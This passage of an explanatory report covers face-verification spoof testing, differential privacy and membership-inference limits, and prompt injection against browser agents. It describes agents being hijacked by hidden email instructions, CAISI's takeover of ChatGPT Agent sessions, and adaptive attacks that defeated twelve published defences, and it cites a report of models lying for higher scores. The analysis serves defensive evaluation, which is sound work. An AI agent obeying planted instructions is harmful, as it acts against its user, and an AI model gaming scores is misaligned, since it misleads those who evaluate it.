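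NIST also changed its limit. An earlier revision called for 90% resistance to each type of attack, according to Identity Week's *NIST updates biometric requirements in digital ID doc*, so up to 10% of attacks of each type could succeed. A later draft on login proposed a limit of 15%. FaceTec, a face-verification company, asked for zero, which no test could have confirmed, and NIST settled on 7%.

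### Grading attacks by effort

FIDO grades artefacts by the time, skill and equipment an attacker needs, and by how hard it is to get a usable image of the victim. An attack belongs in the highest level it reaches on any one of these.

| Level | Time | Skill | Equipment | Examples for faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Up to a day | Layperson | Standard | Printed photograph, photograph on a phone screen, cheap deepfake made from one photograph |
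| B | Up to a week | Proficient | Standard or specialised | Paper mask, video of the victim on a screen, cheap deepfake made from video |
| C | More than a week | Expert | Specialised or custom-built | Silicone mask, 3D-printed face, sophisticated deepfake |

The scheme this one is based on also scores how much the attacker knows about the system and how easily they can obtain a copy. The FIDO Alliance leaves out both factors because anyone can buy the product and practise on it. It expects to regrade attacks as knowledge of them spreads, and in 2023 it added deepfake videos to levels A and B.

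FIDO certification covers only levels A and B, so a certificate doesn't show whether a system can resist silicone masks. Android's list includes 3D-printed masks. Some companies pay for harder tests. Biometric Update's *Incode aces iBeta Level 3 biometric PAD test* describes a test in which all 900 attacks on Incode's system failed. There were 450 attacks on each of two devices, using three types of artefact, including hyper-realistic masks.

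### Inside a certification test

A FIDO laboratory enrols 15 people and chooses six Level A and eight Level B types of artefact. It makes one artefact of each type for each person, 210 in all, and presents each one ten times, which gives 150 attempts per type and 2,100 in total. To pass at the 7% limit, the system may accept no more than ten of the 150 attempts for each type. At the 15% limit, it may accept up to 22. A remote identity system must also accept no more than 84 of the 2,100 attempts overall.

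The laboratory has to check that its artefacts are good enough, for example by trying them on a system without a detector. Otherwise the system being tested might pass only because the masks were poor. The vendor sets the system's sensitivity beforehand and cannot change it during the test. If the system fails to capture a usable image from an artefact, the attempt counts as a failed attack.

The laboratory must also give the vendor its recipes and materials well in advance. The defender can therefore study the attack, which is the reverse of an adaptive attack. FIDO partly makes up for this by requiring the laboratory to tailor four of the eight Level B types to the technology under test.

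FIDO judges each type of attack separately because an attacker can choose which one to use. Suppose a system accepts one kind of paper mask in 140 of 150 attempts and stops everything else. Its average acceptance rate over all 2,100 attempts is 6.7%, which would pass a 7% limit. An attacker who knew this would use that mask and get in 93% of the time.

Android relies more on averages. A Class 3 phone may accept a single type of artefact up to 40% of the time, although Google strongly recommends staying below 7%. At 40%, an attacker with five independent tries has a 92% chance of getting in.

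Android's procedure is also stricter because the tester first moves each fake around the phone in steps of ten degrees to find the position in which it works best, then runs the counted attempts from there. The result therefore shows how the phone performs at its weakest known point, which is where a practised attacker would try.

### What 150 failed attacks establish

If all 150 attempts fail, the rule of three puts the true accept rate below about 2% with 95% confidence. At 80% confidence, the level FIDO uses for its limits on matching errors, the bound is about 1.1%.

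Both bounds assume 150 independent attempts, but the test presents 15 artefacts ten times each. If each artefact either always works or never does, the nine repeats add no information, so the laboratory has only 15 independent trials and the 95% bound rises to 18%. The correct bound is probably between 2% and 18%, depending on how much the outcome varies from one presentation to the next.

A narrow pass is weaker evidence. Ten successes in 150 attempts is a measured rate of 6.7%, but the 95% upper bound is about 11%, even if the attempts are independent. A system that accepts a type of mask 10% of the time would still pass the test about one time in nine.

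Having to pass on all fourteen attack types makes the test much harder than the 7% limit suggests. A system whose true rate of accepting attacks was exactly 7% for every type would have roughly an even chance of passing on each, and about one chance in 10,000 of passing on them all. Vendors therefore have to aim well below the limit, as FIDO expects them to. The Paypers' *iProov's Dynamic Liveness solution earns FIDO Certification* reports that one product went through more than 10,000 tests without accepting an attack, and rejected 0.14% of genuine users. The best detectors are evidently much better than the fingerprint sensors that the 7% figure came from.

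None of these calculations covers a type of artefact that the laboratory did not make.

### Video that never passes through the camera

In an injection attack, the attacker feeds an image or video into the system after the camera. A virtual camera on a computer, for example, can supply a file as if it were live video. The detector then has no paper texture, screen glare or mask edge to find, so it may miss the attack even if it has passed every test for those artefacts.

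The FIDO Alliance excludes injection from its tests of presentation attacks. A vendor of remote identity checks must document its protections against injection, and the laboratory verifies only the documentation. FIDO says future versions may include attempts to break in. ISO/IEC's *General principles, requirements and guidance for security evaluation of biometric systems* (2025) has the same gap, because it leaves communication channels out of scope.

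Phones are better protected. For Classes 2 and 3, Android requires a design that prevents even an attacker who controls the operating system from inserting false data between the sensor and the decision. A bank cannot require this design on a new customer's laptop.

A detector still gives a remote system some protection, because the injected video has to get past it. Some systems flash coloured lights at the user's face in a random order or ask for an unexpected phrase, so that a video prepared in advance will not match. NIST regards these mechanisms as helpful but insufficient. It requires remote identity services to look for virtual cameras and tampered devices, and to analyse what users submit for signs of forgery. Services must measure how often this analysis misses known forgeries and, if asked, report that rate to the organisations that rely on them, but NIST sets no maximum rate.

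The growth rate of injection attacks is hard to establish. NIST's guidelines describe them as an emerging threat that attackers increasingly combine with generative AI, but give no count. The available figures come from companies with a commercial interest. iProov (2026) reports from its own monitoring that injection attacks on Apple's iOS grew by 740% in 2025. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* forecasts more than four billion attacks by 2028, citing a market report that the outlet co-produced. The official warnings make growth plausible, but neither figure is a sound basis for estimating a particular bank's risk.

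Europe's standards body responded with a separate specification, CEN/TS 18099, which Biometric Update described in July 2026 as the only one in operation. Laboratories already test products against it, and iProov's passed at the "High" level, according to a FIDO Alliance notice. The specification is also the starting point for an international standard, ISO/IEC 25456. A joint group of security and biometrics specialists produced the first working draft, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025). The standard was still in development in July 2026 and will probably weight attacks by their complexity.

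The two professions had to work together because they judge an attack's success differently. According to an expert in Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*, biometrics specialists estimate how likely an attack is to work over many trials, while IT security people ask "did I get in or not?" An attacker who manages to inject video can often reuse the method unchanged, so testers would learn little more from 150 repetitions of the same injection than from the first.

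ETSI TS 119 461, a European standard for remote identity checks, already requires injection testing and documented evidence. In the United States, the Kantara Initiative, which certifies services against NIST's guidelines, has added injection detection to its criteria (Biometric Update, *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*).

### Why the industry could agree on a number

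Physical fakes are unusually easy to count. One laboratory can write instructions for making a paper mask, and another can follow them and expect a similar mask. The categories are partly conventional, since FIDO treats prints from two printer models as two types, but everybody uses the same convention. FIDO's secretariat approves the types and checks that laboratories use comparable ones.

Independent laboratories run the tests, so buyers don't have to rely on the vendor's own figures. At one point the FIDO Alliance listed two laboratories accredited for face verification, Ingenium Biometrics and TÜV Informationstechnik. The independence is limited, however, because an editor of FIDO's requirements comes from iProov, which sells products certified under them. Only the vendor may show the laboratory's report to outsiders, so a buyer may know that a product passed but not which mask came closest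 to fooling it.

The harm from a missed fake is also limited, which probably matters more than the 7%. NIST allows a login system with a suitable detector ten consecutive failed attempts before it must impose delays, and up to 100 before it must switch off face recognition. If a fake works 7% of the time and each try is independent, at least one of ten tries will succeed about half the time, and at least one of 100 almost always will. This is tolerable because NIST accepts a face only together with a physical device, such as the owner's phone, so an attacker has to steal a device for every account.

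An attacker doesn't need to steal a phone to attack a remote identity check. FIDO limits each check to five tries, but a fake that works 7% of the time still has about a 30% chance of succeeding at least once, and the attacker can then move on to another victim. Masks limit the number of victims because each one takes work to make, and attacking 10,000 people would require 10,000 of them. A program, however, could generate and inject 10,000 videos. If 7% of those succeeded, the attacker would have 700 accounts.

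## Training with a privacy guarantee and choosing its strength

Laboratories can test face recognition only against the fakes they have made, but developers can prove a limit on how well any attacker can do at membership inference, which means trying to learn whether a given record was in a model's training data. Suppose the hospital trains a language model on discharge letters from its HIV clinic. An insurer who finds out that a patient's letter was among them learns that the patient attended the clinic, even if the model never repeats any of the letter.

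### The limit on an attacker

Differential privacy restricts how much any one record can affect the result of training. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many different models. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in one record, *M* the training procedure, and *S* any set of possible models. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every *S*,

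Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and if ε and δ were both zero the record would make no difference. The δ allows for rare failures. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft written for NIST, gives the example of a procedure that picks one of *n* people at random and publishes that person's data. This procedure satisfies the definition if δ is greater than 1/*n*, so δ should be much smaller than 1/*n*.

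An attack is a rule that examines the trained model and answers yes or no to the question of whether the letter was in the data. Let *S* be all the models for which the rule answers yes. The probability of a yes is the attack's true-positive rate if the letter was in the data, and its false-positive rate if it was not. Substituting these into the definition gives

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

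The proof doesn't depend on how the rule works, so, as with randomised smoothing, it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. It holds even if the attacker knows every other record. Because *D* and *D′* can be swapped, applying the same argument to "no" answers gives a second limit, and the lower of the two applies. The table ignores δ, which is normally tiny.

| ε | Most members an attacker can detect at a 1% false-positive rate | Highest confidence an attacker can reach from an even chance |
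|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 88.1% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 98.2% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

Suppose 1,000 of a town's 100,000 people attend the clinic, and the insurer tests everyone at a 1% false-positive rate, wrongly naming 990 people as patients. At ε = 2, it correctly names at most 74 patients on average, so at least about 93% of the people it names are not patients. At ε = 8, the insurer could find nearly all 1,000 without violating the guarantee.

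### Clipping, noise and accounting

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, Chu and colleagues, 2016) describes the method most developers now use. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights slightly after each batch of examples. The method changes this process as follows.

1. Draw a random batch and calculate the gradient separately for each example. The gradient is the change to the weights that the example calls for.
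2. Clip each gradient *g* to a maximum length *C* by dividing it by max(1, ‖*g*‖/*C*). If *C* is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to 1, and one of length 0.4 stays as it is.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise in proportion to *C*, divide by the batch size, and update the weights.
4. Add the privacy spent in this step to a running total, and stop when the budget runs out.

Ordinary training often clips gradients too, but usually after averaging them, so one very unusual letter could still dominate the average. Clipping each letter's gradient before averaging limits how much any letter can contribute, and the noise is large enough to mask a contribution of that size. Calculating every gradient separately is the slowest part of the method, according to *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide.

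The noise in step 3 doesn't grow with the batch, so larger batches reduce its relative effect. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), a Google Research post, therefore recommends training a much smaller model on much larger batches than one would use without a privacy guarantee.

The simplest way to do the accounting in step 4 is to add up the ε of every training step. For example, ten analyses at ε = 0.1 each have a total ε of at most 1. Over 100,000 training steps this sum becomes far too pessimistic, so Abadi and colleagues invented a tighter method. *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) reports that this method gave provable values of ε below 10 for an algorithm whose earlier analysis had been much looser, and that later work lowered the figure again. The choice of calculation doesn't change the trained model, so a published ε is an upper limit on leakage, not a measurement of it.

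### VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters, in September 2025. Sinha and McKenna describe it as the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). According to the VaultGemma Team's technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), training took 100,000 steps, each on about 518,000 sequences.

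The δ is less strict than it looks. The dataset's 13 trillion tokens make roughly 13 billion sequences, so δ is about 1/*n* rather than well below it. This probably matters little in practice. Near and Darais explain that stricter versions of the definition, which also work with the bell-curve noise used here, rule out the sudden release of a whole record.

Training with privacy substantially reduces a model's quality. The technical report compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a similar model trained without privacy, and with GPT-2, from 2019. These are their scores out of 100 on four of the report's tests.

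| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.16 | 49.28 | not reported |

Google estimates the gap at roughly five years of progress. Some of the gap may have other causes, since VaultGemma uses the data and training recipe of the older Gemma 2.

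In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked several models to write encyclopaedia articles and checked each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, Wikipedia supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims, compared with 50.3% for a Gemma 2 model trained on the same data but twice the size. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although its training ended before those articles existed. VaultGemma made false statements about what it had failed to learn rather than simply leaving it out, which would be a serious fault in a hospital.

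In a smaller experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without a privacy guarantee, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With ε at 13 or below, it learned none, even those that appeared 60 times per pass. Whether a model learns facts can't depend on ε alone, because VaultGemma, which trained on far more data in much larger batches, answers some trivia questions correctly at ε = 2.

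VaultGemma appears to have no stronger successor. Ramesh and colleagues still used it as their privately pre-trained model in September 2026. Google has meanwhile turned to adapting existing models privately. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presents a workflow for companies with a narrower threat model, in which the attacker tries to extract the company's own fine-tuning data.

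### What counts as one record

The definition compares datasets that differ in one record, and the developer decides what a record is. For VaultGemma, it is a sequence. Sinha and McKenna explain that the model essentially does not learn a private fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally supply a fact that appears in many.

The guarantee weakens quickly as a person's text spreads over more sequences. Removing two sequences means applying the definition twice, so the factor e² becomes e⁴. A letter that runs across two sequences therefore has a guarantee of only ε = 4, and the attacker's maximum true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate rises from 7.4% to 54.6%. According to the technical report, Google's data mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and repeated sequences count as separate records. A sequence included seven times therefore has a guarantee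 of ε = 14, which puts almost no limit on the attacker. An attack that successful may not be feasible, but the proof no longer rules it out.

Near and Darais consider the choice of unit in many ways more important than ε. They imagine a customer who buys 610 of the 632 pumpkin spice lattes that a coffee stand sells in October. If the unit is a single sale, the guarantee hides whether she bought one more or one fewer, but not whether she bought fewer than 30 or more than 200. Similarly, if the unit is a single taxi trip, the results can still reveal where a regular passenger lives.

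They recommend protecting all of a person's data together by default. A developer can do this by keeping only a fixed number of records from each person and adding more noise. Sinha and McKenna agree that protection for each user would be better where the data clearly belong to particular users. Text from the web often does not, so Google chose to protect sequences instead. That reason does not apply to the hospital, which knows which patient each letter concerns.

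### What NIST tells evaluators to check

Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) published NIST's final guidelines on differential privacy, Special Publication 800-226, in March. They cover any use of the technique, from sales statistics to language models. The guidelines keep the pyramid from the 2023 draft, in which each part of a privacy guarantee depends on the parts below it. The top holds ε and the unit of privacy. The middle holds the algorithm and whether the code implements it correctly. The base holds the threat model, access to the raw data and how the organisation collected the data.

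An evaluator who reads only the top can miss important risks. For example, if a thief copies the clinic's letters from its server, the privacy guarantee on the model trained on them does not protect them. The draft also advises against writing your own implementation, because mistakes are easy to make and can invalidate the guarantee.

Fine-tuning with a privacy guarantee protects only the data used for fine-tuning. The VaultGemma Team warns that if the underlying model had already memorised somebody's address, the fine-tuned model may still reveal it. The guarantee also doesn't cover the prompts that people type later. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026), researchers privately fine-tuned a small model at ε = 2, 4 and 8, then tried to match the model's internal signals to the prompts that produced them. They succeeded for all 1,500 prompts at every setting.

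Differential privacy also does not prevent conclusions that other people's data would support anyway. If the model learns from the clinic's letters that doctors prescribe a certain combination of drugs only for HIV, the insurer can infer that a person has HIV when it sees that combination in their prescriptions.

### The dispute over large ε

The NIST draft reports a consensus that ε ≤ 1 gives strong protection in most cases. Many deployments still use values up to 20. According to the draft, experiments have shown that values near the upper end of this range do not always give meaningful protection, although they may in some settings.

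Developers choose large values of ε because small ones reduce accuracy too much, but large ones can also reduce accuracy and slow training. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes training a three-billion-parameter model to prefer the answers that people had preferred. Without privacy, the model ranked 64% of the test pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. With ε = 16, it ranked 55% correctly and took six times as long to train, even though, by the formula above, this value rules out practically no attacks.

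In *Comment on "NIST SP 800-226"*, Cummings, Hod and colleagues (2024) told NIST that differential privacy's quick move from theory to practice had exposed many open questions about how to deploy it effectively. Critics object that when ε is large, the guarantee can be empty despite its reassuring name. They are right mathematically, because a company that advertises ε = 16 has proved almost nothing about whether an attacker can detect a particular record.

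Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, replies that the difficulty of interpreting ε is a poor reason to prefer methods with no guarantee, and that citing it misleads decision-makers into choosing unsafe methods. A hospital that only deletes names from its letters doesn't have to interpret ε, but it may protect its patients much less than differential privacy would. Near and Darais cite Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, birth date and gender together uniquely identify 87% of Americans.

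Defenders also argue that real attackers are weaker than the one in the standard proof, who is assumed to see the model after every training step. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) argues that private training protects against someone who holds the weights, while a deployed model usually exposes only its answers. This is a fair objection for a company as long as its weights stay secret. It does not apply to VaultGemma, whose weights anyone can download.

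### Why an audit cannot replace the proof

A privacy audit measures leakage by attacking. In the simplest design, the auditor trains many models, half of them with a chosen record and half without, and has an attacker guess which are which. Rearranging the earlier inequality turns the score into a lower limit:

ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate)

An attack that detects 3% of members at a 1% false-positive rate shows that ε is at least 1.1. If the proof gives ε ≤ 8, the true value is between 1.1 and 8. Attackers with realistic access typically demonstrate an ε far below the proven limit, and defenders cite this as evidence that a large ε can be safe in practice. But attackers with all the capabilities the proof assumes can come close to the limit, so at least part of the gap comes from testing with weaker attackers.

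Some of the gap can also come from the size of the audit. Even if the attacker never makes a mistake, testing 1,000 models trained without the record shows, by the rule of three, that the false-positive rate is below about 0.3%, which demonstrates an ε of only 5.8. Demonstrating ε = 8 would take about 9,000 models trained with the record and 9,000 without it. Training a large language model 18,000 times is impractical. Some audit designs need less computation, but they too measure only the leakage that their own attack finds.

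Google's VaultGemma Team gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. It never did, even approximately, while every earlier Gemma model sometimes did. If the passages were a random sample, the rule of three would put the share of memorised passages below three in a million, so up to about 38,000 of the 13 billion training sequences could still be memorised. A different kind of prompt might also have drawn out memorised text that this one missed. VaultGemma's privacy proof doesn't depend on a sample or a choice of prompt, though it covers only one sequence at a time.

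Audits are still worth running because they can catch errors in the code. If an attack demonstrates an ε of 3 for a model with a claimed ε of 2, either the proof or the program is wrong.

### Picking a value

NIST set a limit of 7% for fake faces but has not set one for ε. Gary Howarth, who co-wrote the final guidelines, says in NIST's announcement that "there is no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness." Practitioners have not found one either. Desfontaines, who worked on extending differential privacy across a large technology company, calls his partial answers "largely unscientific" in *Lowering the cost of anonymization*.

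The hospital can at least start from the harm it wants to limit. If it decides that no attacker should detect more than 5% of patients at a 1% false-positive rate, e^ε can be at most 5, so ε can be at most 1.6 for each patient. If it keeps up to four letters from each patient, the limit for each letter is 0.4. If it accepted 50% instead of 5%, the limit for each patient would be 3.9. The proof is equally valid for both figures, so to choose between them the hospital has to compare the harm of exposing a patient's diagnosis with the harm of a model that gets more medical facts wrong.

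## Browser agents and prompt injection

Whichever ε the hospital chooses, it has a proven limit on what an attacker can learn. No such limit has been proven for a language model that reads text written by strangers, as browser agents routinely do. A browser agent is a language model that operates a web browser for its user, viewing pages, clicking, filling in forms and sending messages. The agent described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) can also run code and access files in services such as Google Drive.

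In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden text telling the agent to forward the last month of internal messages. If a hospital secretary asks an agent to summarise her inbox, the agent may read the hidden text and send the messages. The attacker doesn't need to know who she is, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes.

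### Why a model confuses data with instructions

Websites long had a similar weakness called SQL injection. A visitor could type a database command into a box meant for a name, and the database would run it. Developers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that it never treats the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, the NCSC's David C warned that prompt injection may never have such a fix.

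A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the web page as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in how it processes them separates instructions from content. Developers can train a model to favour the user's instructions, or put markers around outside text. Both make attacks harder, but the model has only learned a tendency to treat the two differently, and an attacker can look for wording that overcomes it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Outlook on AI Browser Security Is Bleak* reports that OpenAI expects the problem never to be fully solved.

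Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" if it has authority and can be tricked into using it for someone who has none. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. The harm an attacker can do therefore depends on the agent's authority. A model that can only write summaries will at worst write a false one, but an agent with the secretary's logins can send email, share files and make payments as her. The websites are unlikely to block these requests because they come from her own session.

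Jeffrey's *Claude for Chrome arrives despite 11% prompt injection success rate* describes a demonstration from August 2025. Researchers at Brave, a browser company, used malicious Reddit posts to manipulate the agent in Comet, Perplexity's rival browser, and gained access to users' Gmail accounts.

### The US government's test of ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. VentureBeat reports that the agent scored 95% on a pre-launch test of whether it ignored irrelevant instructions on web pages. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST, then attacked the released product with OpenAI's agreement.

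According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the CAISI team found two traditional security vulnerabilities in the software around ChatGPT Agent's model. At first the team thought attackers couldn't exploit them because of other protections. It then combined them with agent hijacking (also called indirect prompt injection), and the combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have remotely controlled the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where they had logged in. The team used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the vulnerabilities, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day of the team reporting them.

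The 95% and 50% figures are compatible because they measure different things. The first test checked whether the model ignored stray instructions, while CAISI checked whether skilled people could take over a session using any method they liked. A deployer needs to know the latter, and testing the model alone could not have shown it because two of the three weaknesses were outside the model.

### Releasing an agent with a known failure rate

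A month after that test, Anthropic had to decide whether to release Claude for Chrome, a browser extension with similar powers. Jeffrey reports that attacks in the company's tests succeeded 23.6% of the time before it added safeguards and 11.2% afterwards. Anthropic judged the 11.2% rate too high for general release and gave the extension to 1,000 paying subscribers, partly to learn about attacks it had not thought of. The extension could not open financial sites by default, and it had to ask before buying, publishing or sharing sensitive data. Simon Willison, the independent researcher who coined the term "prompt injection", called the 11.2% rate "catastrophic".

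By a wider launch that autumn, Anthropic had a test in which an adaptive attacker made 100 attempts in each environment. Between 7.6% and 11.1% of attacks succeeded with the old safeguards, depending on the model, and between 1.4% and 2.4% succeeded with the new ones, so changing the safeguards made more difference than changing the model.

### Current success rates

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public tracker of risks from AI agents in December 2026. iAfrica reports that attackers compromised the most resistant model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and the least resistant, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 94.3% of the time. Open-weight models, which users can download, generally did worse than closed ones. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model. A hospital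 that runs an open-weight model on its own computers, perhaps to keep patient data private, would have to supply most of the defenses itself.

The attackers behind such figures are less capable than they may sound. The version of Gray Swan's injection benchmark that Anthropic used in September 2026 has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Contestants in public competitions wrote the attacks, and Gray Swan kept those that worked on many models. The benchmark therefore simulates an attacker who has a collection of proven attacks and 15 tries but doesn't study one particular target.

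Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 also reports tests with other attackers. "Safeguards" in the table means those aimed specifically at injection.

| Test | Attacker | Tries per scenario | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | Ready-made attacks from competitions | 15 | 1.0% chance of at least one success | Not reported |
| Browser, 110 scenarios | Professional red-teamers' attacks, developed against an older model | 10 | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | No successes |
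| Operating a computer through its screen, 14 scenarios | Program trained on the same scenarios | 200 | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Program trained on the same scenarios | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 scenarios |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Stronger version of that program | 200 | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 scenarios |

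Anthropic calls the threat model in the last row highly permissive because real attackers don't usually know the deployment they are attacking, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. That argument is reasonable for a hospital's private system, but less so for a browser agent that anyone can buy, since attackers can practise on it as they can on a phone's face recognition.

The browser result with safeguards is the most encouraging, but also the easiest to overrate. Anthropic calls these safeguards auto mode. They scan incoming content for hidden instructions and separately block dangerous actions. No attack succeeded in 110 scenarios, but by the rule of three, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be 2.7%, even if the scenarios were a random sample of what users meet. The red-teamers had also developed their attacks against an older model, not against auto mode. In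 July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a similar result, with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios. In the September tests, one attack got past auto mode on another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.

A safeguard against one threat can weaken protection against another. When Fable 5.1's safeguards flag a request as possibly helping with a cyberattack, they pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger program, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and all the successful injections were among those requests. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, although those may have contained milder attacks.

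Scores also go out of date quickly. In July 2026, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attacks on Gray Swan's benchmark had a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Claude Opus 5 within 15 tries. The September card gives 4.8%, so Opus 5 would have met a 3% acceptance limit in July but not in September. Between the two reports, the reported test gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and suspicious requests began going to an older model.

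Other developers publish less. A mid-2026 VentureBeat comparison found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 reported injection results only for connections to outside services, tested with known attacks, and that Google had published no injection results for Gemini 3. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 resisted most injections typed directly into a chat but did worse against those in tools and outside content, which is how injections reach a browser agent. On Gray Swan's July benchmark, the most capable version of GPT-5.6 had a 20.0% chance of being successfully attacked within 15 tries.

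### Why repeated attempts are not independent

A low success rate per attack offers little protection when attackers can easily try again. The Decoder reported that in a spring 2025 competition, nearly 2,000 people launched 1.8 million attacks on AI agents. About 3.4% of the attacks succeeded, and every agent failed at least once.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

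1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, as in the phishing example. For prompt injection, the formula's result can be far too high or far too low.

The formula for independent attempts overstates the risk when some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an agent always falls for the attack in one scenario out of 100 and never in the other 99. The average success rate is 1%, but 100 attempts on a randomly chosen scenario still have only a 1% chance of success. Real results fall between this case and full independence. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. In the browser test of Fable 5.1 without safeguards, the 29 successful attempts fell in only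 10 scenarios, whereas independent attempts would have succeeded in about 26.

Treating attempts as independent can understate the risk when the attacker learns from failures, because each attempt is then better than the last. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* compares single prompts with conversations, averaging about five prompts, in which the attacker kept adjusting. Single prompts worked against GPT-5.4 2.7% of the time, so at least one of five independent prompts should have worked about 13% of the time, but the conversations succeeded 24.7% of the time. For Amazon's Nova Micro, the same calculation predicts over 99%, but the conversations succeeded 30.9% of the time. Cisco's attackers talked to the models directly, which someone hiding text in a web page usually cannot do, so the size of the effect may not carry over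 to browser agents.

Outcomes for different targets are also correlated. Suppose 3,000 hospital staff use the same agent and an attacker sends them all the same email. Because every agent runs the same model, an email that hijacks one will probably hijack many of the others. The hospital is therefore more likely to have almost no agents hijacked, or hundreds, than the 30 or so that a 1% success rate suggests.

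A deployer should therefore ask for rates measured at several numbers of attempts, broken down by scenario, instead of calculating them from a single figure. Cisco proposes a similar rule that people should review a model by hand before deployment if its failure rate in conversations exceeds its rate for single prompts by more than 15 percentage points. Eight of the 15 models Cisco tested had a larger gap.

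### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Many researchers have published defences with attack success rates near zero, which would make these calculations unimportant if the rates held up. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve of these defences, some designed against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks. The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, or automatic attacks not designed for the defence being tested. None of the twelve withstood an attack adapted to it, and the same was true of the image classifiers that Tramèr and colleagues had examined five years earlier.

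In the automatic attacks, a program repeatedly proposed some text, tried it on the defended model, scored the result and used the score to write a better version. The table gives the success rates.

| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Training the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
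| A separate filter that looks for attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| A hidden check the attacker is assumed not to know | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case; MELON 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew its design |

Spotlighting puts markers in the prompt to distinguish trusted text from outside content. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside content, so that the model is less likely to disregard it. Against a fixed set of attacks, success rates for attacks on these two defenses were as low as 1%. For MetaSecAlign, another defense, the attack success rate rose from a reported 2% to 96% when the attacks were adapted to it. The original figures were accurate for the attacks the designers had tried, but they were almost no help in predicting how the defenses would perform against an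 attacker who had read the paper.

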